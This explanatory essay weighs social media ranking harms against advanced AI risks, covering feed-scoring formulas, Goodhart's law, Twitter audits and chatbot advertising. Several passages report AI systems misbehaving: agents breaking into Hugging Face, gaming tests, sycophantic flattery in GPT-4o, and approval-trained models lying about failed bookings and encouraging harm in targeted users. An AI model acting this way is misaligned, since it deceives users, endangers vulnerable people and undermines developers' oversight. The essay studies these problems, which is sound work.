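# How a society should divide its attention between advanced AI and social media harms

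## The two technologies and the question of priorities

Private companies put social media and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into wide use before governments had settled how to oversee them. Platform harms are those that people attribute to social media, including compulsive use, poorer mental health, abuse and damage to public debate. Parents, courts and legislatures have argued over them for years. Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next. Its dangers range from fraud and cyberattacks to systems that their owners cannot stop.

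Legislators, researchers and newspapers have limited time, money and space, so work on advanced AI may leave less for social media harms, and vice versa. People disagree about the right split. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much social media feeds harm teenagers or how soon AI could act beyond human control, and partly about how much weight to give documented harm compared with a catastrophe that may never happen.

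### Recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. Platforms hold far more material than anyone will look at (Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their own feeds), so the order matters a great deal.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the central step in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from 2023. The software takes every post it could show, predicts how likely this particular user is to engage with each one, and sorts the list from the highest prediction to the lowest. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Companies mix the signals differently. Narayanan lists a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments for Facebook, expected watch time for YouTube, and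 apparently a blend of likes, comments and play time for TikTok. On a platform of the Facebook type, the score of a post looks roughly like this:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose the weights are 1 for a like and 10 for a comment, and ignore reshares. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3. An argument about parking with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.65, so it ranks above the photo. Real systems have more parts. Lawfare describes content ranking as several interacting models, with a goal that can vary by platform and even by feature within a platform.

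Social media companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure it immediately. An executive may care about advertising revenue, users who return next month and perhaps civic goods, but the software can't use those to decide which post to show one person at this moment. It can use clicks and skipped videos, which it records within seconds for every post. Advertising also gives platforms an incentive to promote whatever people are most likely to click, like or comment on, as Moehring notes in a paper on Reddit's news feed. Engagement is thus a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what a machine's makers or users want.

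Ranking software has also gained influence over time. In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they followed. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and later designs, above all TikTok's, chose what to show users based on predictions, with little regard to whom they followed. Small adjustments can have large effects. In Narayanan's simplified simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users would see a post barely reduced its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold.

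Despite that influence, a recommender system only ranks posts. Someone else makes them, and people decide what to do after reading them.

### AI models and agents

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a company sets by training the model on data. Recommender systems contain models too, but each makes one narrow kind of prediction. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts by learning to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on questions and tasks, strengthening behaviour that people or automatic checks rate highly. The same model can draft a contract, translate a letter and find the fault in a program. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, can take in a million tokens at once, according to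 TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A million tokens would fill several long novels.

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. A surrounding program passes the model's output to a web browser, command line or email account and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it. An agent repairing software might open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try another change, all without human intervention. This is now ordinary work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices.

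The recommender system behind a feed picks from a list of existing items, and its effects pass through the people who look at them. An agent instead works in a loop, taking one step after another, and can delete files, move money or write to strangers. Nobody has listed its possible steps in advance, and its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. A plain chatbot falls between the two because it produces new text but leaves the acting to the user.

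### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called generalised artificial intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This definition leaves open how much work counts as "most", how skilled the people are, and whether a system that needs constant checking would qualify.

Partly for this reason, forecasters often name narrower milestones, which differ from one forecaster to another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a system that could fully automate AI research from one that could do every digital task. A company might automate all of its own research while its systems were still poor at tax law, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone.

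The dates differ as well. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it higher. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who mainly fear extreme risks from AI generally agree that those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

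### Governance, research and public attention

A society can respond to a problem with governance (laws, regulators and courts), research (money and trained people) and public attention (news coverage, worry and political time).

Research on AI can run ahead of news coverage and the law. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, when, Mother Jones observes, the US midterm elections were dominating the news. The magazine also points out that such evaluators get only the access that company policies allow, because legal requirements for independent audits are still taking shape. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where documented working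 weeks on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) rose 77% between January and September. Growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Public worry can run ahead too. A legislature under pressure can pass a law before anyone has measured whether it would help.

Some kinds of effort are also much easier to redirect than others. A legislator can spend an afternoon on either social media or AI, but a specialist in adolescent psychiatry cannot quickly switch to testing AI agents, and a regulator can act only within the powers the law gives it. A claim like "AI deserves 70% of the effort" is therefore nearly meaningless until someone specifies whether it refers to legislative time, grant money or news coverage.

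### Three positions

Some people hold that advanced AI is the larger danger and that society neglects it. They argue that a social media feed may make many people's lives worse, but AI that escapes human control could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", in the words of METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones. The magazine adds that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

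Others put present, documented harms first. The people whom social media has hurt are alive now, courts can examine what happened to them, and lawmakers have remedies to try. They argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on assumptions nobody can yet check, and that these forecasts draw effort away from people who need it.

Some people see social media feeds and advanced AI as one problem, powerful technology released under weak oversight, and so think it is a mistake to rank them. If they are right, much the same rules on disclosure, outside testing and liability might work for both. People who take this view often rely on the precursor argument, that social media was an early, weaker instance of the dangers of advanced AI and its history therefore predicts how those dangers will develop.

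### AI systems at the end of 2026

The case for putting AI first is weaker if these systems can do less than their test scores suggest, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65. The lead is thin, and Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 when Fable runs at a setting below its maximum.

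METR measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to models, and work out the task length, in human time, at which a model still succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated this work with far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline figures from The Information, which are that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one human working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow about tenfold in a year.

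The same update found weaknesses. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success, works well in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue.

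Figures from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

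The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He seems right about AI's current ability, but the trend is harder to read. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied, yet their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at them.

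At their best, AI systems do things that few people can. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a formal language that lets a computer check each step. The result should count as provisional until independent mathematicians confirm it. In early December, Mowshowitz relayed in *AI #197* calls from US agencies and eight large technology companies to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers. He linked the episode to AI but was still waiting for a clearer picture. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, solves extremely hard problems but often fails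 to work out what the user wanted.

AI systems also help to build their successors, which people call recursive self-improvement once each generation speeds up the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The researchers estimate that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The doubling refers to scores on well-specified tests, so Naam's objection applies here too. It also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. Outsiders cannot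 settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Researchers at METR and Anthropic remain unsure how to interpret the evidence they saw.

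## Feed ranking as an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal

### The precursor argument

The idea that social media gave early warning of the dangers of advanced AI comes mainly from two sources, which concern different dangers. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk from March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and said that humanity lost. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that studies how the technology industry's incentives shape its products. Their "second contact" was with generative models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which they wanted society to deal with before it came to depend on them. They called an "AGI apocalypse" a real concern but said they had not come to talk about it.

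Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, worries about machines beyond human control. He used feeds as an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and leave it to find the method. According to the summary *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, Russell warns that a machine with an ill-considered objective won't detect that anything is wrong. In the book, he describes what he thinks simple click-maximising software did to politics, then writes, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

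Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Recommender systems were the first AI that very large numbers of people used every day.
2. Companies built them to increase engagement, a proxy goal.
3. The software did increase engagement, and in doing so it caused damage that nobody intended, such as addiction and polarisation.
4. Companies were racing each other for attention, so none of them could afford to stop.
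5. By the time the damage was obvious, elections, journalism and children's friendships ran through the platforms, and governments found them hard to regulate.
6. Advanced AI also has proxy goals, competing companies and late oversight, and it is far more capable.
7. Advanced AI will therefore do the same kind of damage on a larger scale, unless people act sooner this time.

Premises 2 and 3 are a technical claim that a proxy goal does damage when software pursues it well. Premise 4 is a commercial claim about competition. Harris has since extended it to AI companies, arguing in a discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology that many of them race for technological dominance even while they lose money. Premise 5 is an institutional claim that law moves slowly. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, put a version of it to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca,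 he said AI companies were following social media's playbook of building too fast for governments to react while working to slow regulators down.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. In its summary of *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology blames social media's failure on "broken business models", a commercial explanation. If that explanation is complete, companies would have chosen engagement even with a better goal available, and we can learn little about machines from the episode. The technical claim needs its own evidence, and feeds are a good place to look for it because researchers can compare what a ranker selects with what users say they wanted.

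### How a post gets its place in a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking software than any other major platform. According to the notes that accompany the code (X, 2026), the system first gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A model derived from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then uses the user's history to estimate how likely they are to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. As on Facebook, a post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, but on X blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. After some adjustments, the system puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed.

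*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through, describes the version of the feed-ranking system that X released in August 2026. The system selects 35 posts for the feed from a few thousand candidates. Its model makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234.

Suppose a user would be glad to see a neighbour's guide to bleeding a radiator, and would rather not see a stranger sneering at the party she votes for. Suppose also that the model gives the guide a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a report. For the sneer it predicts a 4% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a reply and a 1-in-2,000 chance of a report. Ignoring the other predictions, the sums are:

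guide: (0.5 × 0.20) + (5 × 0.01) − (234 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.148

sneer: (0.5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.08) − (234 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.303

The sneer scores about twice as high as the guide, although the user is five times as likely to like the guide and fifty times as likely to report the sneer. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers the sneer's score to 0.227, still well above the guide's. The user will probably reply to the sneer because it annoys her, and the formula gives an annoyed reply the same weight as a friendly one.

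The large penalty for a report helps less than it seems to, because the weights multiply this viewer's predicted probabilities, and reports are so rare that their predicted probability is usually tiny. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Before the discount for strangers is applied, the guide would rank above the sneer only if the predicted chance of this viewer reporting the sneer rose above about 1 in 860. X's list of predicted actions doesn't include whether the user will be glad to have seen the post. The closest entry is the chance that she will mark it "not interested".

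### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down once monetary authorities tried to use them for control.

Part of the problem is simple selection. Write a post's engagement score as S = V + E, where V is its value to the user and E is everything else that makes people click or reply, such as irritation or a misleading headline. Measure each from its average, and suppose for simplicity that they are independent and follow bell curves. The expected value of a post with score s is then:

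E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

Var means variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from post to post. If V and E vary equally, a post that scores two points above average has an expected value only one point above average. Ranking by engagement then still beats choosing at random. It becomes worse than random when users dislike what provokes engagement, strongly enough that the expected value of a post falls as its score S rises.

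People also adapt what they post to the ranking target. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often users clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, as Narayanan recounts in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. On TikTok, where watching a video to the end is a strong signal, clips under 15 seconds still dominated after the company lifted its length limit, and Narayanan suspects the signal is the reason. American politicians learned to be less civil because rude posts drew more attention. In each case the posts changed while the ranking software stayed the same, so a target that worked reasonably well at launch could get worse with use.

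Goodhart's law doesn't predict the size of the gap between target and value. The gap could be too small to matter, so someone has to measure it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's personalised feed with the newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's personalised feed and covered the page so that the participant did not see them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. They showed participants both sets, mixed in random order, and asked whether each tweet was political, what emotions it expressed,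 how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The newest-first list reflects whom the user chose to follow, so the difference between the lists shows what Twitter's selection added. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, so it had less room to pick out striking results afterwards.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
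| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. On a bell curve, a fall of 0.18 SD moves the average from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. That is a modest effect on what users wanted, but the effect on anger is large.

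The last two rows matter most for the technical claim. Across all tweets, the ranker did slightly better (+0.06) than a plain newest-first list at showing people what they said they wanted, which is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want. On political tweets it did worse, and this is the case where score and value move in opposite directions.

A few weeks after the audit, Twitter published its scoring weights. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a like for half a retweet. Weights like these would favour tweets that people argue with. That may explain the audit's result for politics, though the audit did not test this.

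A defender of engagement ranking could reply that surveys are a worse guide to what people want than their behavior. People may tell a researcher that they want calm politics and then seek out arguments, and Twitter's internal experiments found that the ranked feed made users spend more time on the site. The audit can't show which preference is the real one. Readers of the ranked tweets reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness (0.12 SD). Still, a company that defends its feed by saying it gives users what they want should be concerned when users say otherwise about a whole category of posts.

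Milli and colleagues then tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are also a proxy, with their own bias. A further version, which broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

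The study is limited as evidence of damage. It took a single snapshot, recording how people felt right after reading a tweet, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, who studied the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how warmly people felt toward the opposing party. There is good evidence that the proxy differs from what users say they want, but much weaker evidence that this difference does lasting harm.

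### Changing users to make them predictable

Russell went further in the first Reith Lecture, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed. He said the software learned to change the user's mind, "by making the user more predictable", although its designers had expected it to raise clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. A ranker can better guess what a predictable person will click, and so gets more clicks from them. Russell added that people with extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable, so software that learns from clicks would come to favour posts that push people towards extremes.

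Whether a feed ranker could change users' tastes in order to raise engagement depends on how far ahead it is built to optimise. A short-sighted ranker chooses posts to maximise expected engagement now, E[rₜ], where rₜ is the engagement at step t. Its objective doesn't include the effect of a post on the user's tastes next month. A long-horizon ranker maximises expected total engagement over T steps, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. Because today's posts affect the user's later tastes, and those tastes affect later engagement, changing the user can increase this total.

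Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues simulated both kinds in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each taste as an angle on a circle and started their simulated users near 130°. The closer an item was to a user's taste, the more engagement it produced. Users' tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, which created an incentive for recommenders to move them there.

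They scored each recommender in three ways. The first score measures ordinary engagement. The other two measure how well the items users chose would have suited their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The team also trained "penalised" recommenders, whose target included all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by random-feed tastes |
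|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users to one spot on the circle, where they chose items they would not have wanted before. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Penalties largely fixed the problem, which is unsurprising because the penalised versions were trained on the same measures used to judge them in the table. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight.

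This shows that Russell's mechanism can work in a world designed to reward manipulation. The designers acknowledge that they built it this way and that real settings may not reward manipulation.

Sceptics doubt that feed rankers on real platforms have changed users' tastes to get more clicks. They argue that changing what a person wants is slow and difficult, and that the extra clicks would be hard to detect beside the much easier gains from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel may lead to many more clicks, but the person may simply have learned that the channel exists, with no change in taste. Most rankers also optimise for the short term. The score that X publishes adds up predicted reactions to one post and has no term for the user's future tastes.

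The point about short-sightedness is weaker than it looks. Carroll and colleagues describe long-horizon training as a growing trend and cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved results on real services. Platforms also test competing versions of a ranker and keep the ones that retain users. Even a ranker trained only on the next click can therefore be selected for its effects over weeks.

Feedback can shift users' tastes even when the recommender doesn't plan ahead. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a loop in which popular items get more recommendations, people grow to like what they see often, and their clicks make those items more popular still. Users become more predictable, although nobody intended it, but not necessarily more extreme. This loop draws everyone towards the same small set of popular material, whereas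 Russell describes a drift to political extremes.

The other half of the objection, that the effect is too small to show, is harder to answer. Studies of YouTube cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they sought those channels out. Usage data alone can't settle the question either because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, the user ends up satisfied whether the ranker has learned their tastes or altered them. A proper test would assign some people to an unranked feed for many months and then check whether the people who kept the ranked one had become easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence on real users' preferences had "yet to be measured".

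*Human Compatible* is much less careful. It lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of click-maximising software, and none of this research comes close to supporting that claim.

### What carries over to AI agents

AI training has the same gap between target and intention, because the ratings and automatic checks that developers use are also proxies for what they want. Chatbots trained on user approval can learn to flatter, and AI agents have found ways to pass tests without doing the work. Fixing these problems will probably resemble YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, with developers replacing a faulty target and then having to watch for faults in the new one.

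Premise 6 assumes that greater capability makes a bad proxy more harmful. Carroll and colleagues' simulation supports that. When engagement was the only target, the long-horizon recommender served users worse than the short-sighted one, with its three scores totalling 6.33 against 9.69. But with the penalties in place it served them better, by 16.05 to 12.90. A stronger optimiser gets more of whatever its target rewards, so greater capability can help or hurt users depending on the target, and choosing the target well matters more.

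More capable models may also make better targets possible. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge the tweets' emotions and hostility, and its labels led to broadly the same results as the readers' own. A language model can often distinguish a friendly reply from a furious one, which a click counter can't do. Some of the damage in premise 3 came from crude measurement, and that part may not recur.

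The comparison doesn't extend to control. Unlike an agent, a ranker makes no plans and has no tools, so it can't interfere with an engineer who wants to change it. If the company alters a weight, the next feed changes. Twitter kept its weights in a separate file because staff adjusted them so often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*.

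Outsiders can inspect less than this suggests. The sixty or so scoring weights are plain numbers in a settings file, but the probabilities they multiply come from a trained model whose workings nobody can read directly. In 2023 Twitter withheld its models and training data to protect users' privacy. X has since released a small pre-trained version of its model, but researchers told Engadget that the code it published in January 2026 did not offer useful transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). An AI agent is harder still to inspect and adjust, because its behaviour comes almost entirely from the trained model and it has no short list of weights to turn down. Its developer can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but the last two work only if the agent can't get round them, a problem that never arises with a ranker.

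In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris described the software behind feeds as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". "Misaligned" is defensible, at least for political posts on Twitter, but "went rogue" is wrong because the platforms could change their rankers at any time. When YouTube disliked the results of optimizing for clicks, it changed the target. Where companies left a harmful target in place, the reason has to lie with the companies. The history of feeds therefore gives some support to the fear that developers will train powerful systems towards the wrong goals, but none to the fear that such systems will resist correction. Evidence for the second fear has to come from AI agents themselves.

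## The same commercial incentives in chatbots and AI companions

Platforms that kept a harmful ranking target presumably did so because it made money. The commercial claim in the precursor argument is that AI companies will also choose profit over avoiding harm. Chatbots are the best test of this claim so far, because people use them much as they use social media, often daily and for free. Some people also use AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character.

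Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He has warned that AI could repeat social media's record of addiction and division on a much larger scale, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind's CEO says AI could repeat the toxic pitfalls*. He wants companies to build AI that helps people rather than manipulating them, and to test it rigorously before releasing it widely.

### Five attributes of social media

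In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders named five attributes of social media that had harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization.

Some people expected AI companies to come under pressure to put ads in conversations, where users would struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one, and they were right about the ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026, and within 200 days they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and OpenAI was extending the ads to 89 countries (Geo News, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*, 2026). OpenAI has also tested ads that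 appear while ChatGPT is still working on its answer (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

There is no good evidence yet that ChatGPT's answers include paid recommendations. OpenAI says that ads are separate from answers and don't influence them, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's ad business and helped build Meta's, said at a conference that ads had never before entered "as intimate an environment as ChatGPT". AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that he also said OpenAI sometimes refuses its advertising partners' requests. OpenAI can change the policy behind those refusals.

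Surveillance has followed advertising, as Schneier and Sanders expected. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI's ad system uses a language model to work out from several turns of conversation what a user wants, then runs an auction among advertisers. For users with personalised ads, it can also draw on past chats. Chatbot users often type out worries about money or a lump they have found, which a social media platform would have to guess from clicks.

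Chatbots don't resemble social media much when it comes to virality, because a chat usually has one reader and nothing in it spreads by itself. Schneier and Sanders mainly worried that AI would fill social media with fake people and invented stories, and they cited a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that someone appeared to be running with ChatGPT. Such uses of AI would make social media worse without making chatbots work like social media.

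Lock-in looks weaker for chatbots than for social media, because people can leave ChatGPT without persuading their friends to leave too. Anthropic mocked chatbot ads in its Super Bowl commercials in February 2026, and daily downloads of its Claude app rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000. Claude's daily users rose by only 11% after the Super Bowl, so many of the people who downloaded the app may just have been curious. Schneier and Sanders expected lock-in to come from an assistant's stored knowledge of its user and from the user's emotional attachment, both of which grow with time.

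As for monopolization, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of people who use AI tools had tried ChatGPT, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini and 30% for Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI's lead is large, but its rivals' models are about as good, and people can try them in minutes.

### How approval turns into flattery

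Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, doesn't depend on advertising. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

The cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever kinds of response score highly on the reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of these signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company also chooses how much each signal counts.

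In a simplified version with two signals, the reward is:

reward = quality + b × approval

Here b is the weight on user approval. Suppose a user asks about putting his savings into a food truck. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If b is 0.5, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.00. If b is 1.5, the flattering answer does, 1.80 to 1.65. The order flips when b passes 1, even though nobody asked for flattery and neither answer has changed. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so a small change in b can change how the model responds in general.

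OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. An update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using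 ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User approval failed here both as a training target and as a safety check. If people prefer agreeable answers, this distorts the training and then makes the distorted model look good in a user trial. The quick withdrawal counts in OpenAI's favour, and few platforms have dropped a bad ranking target within a week. But this failure was large enough to become obvious in two days, and a slower drift towards flattery could pass the same checks and remain in the model.

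### Training on nothing but approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

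| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking had worked |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

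The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the other 98% properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so a developer relying only on those tests would have missed the problem.

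Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, though the model scored better on the tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

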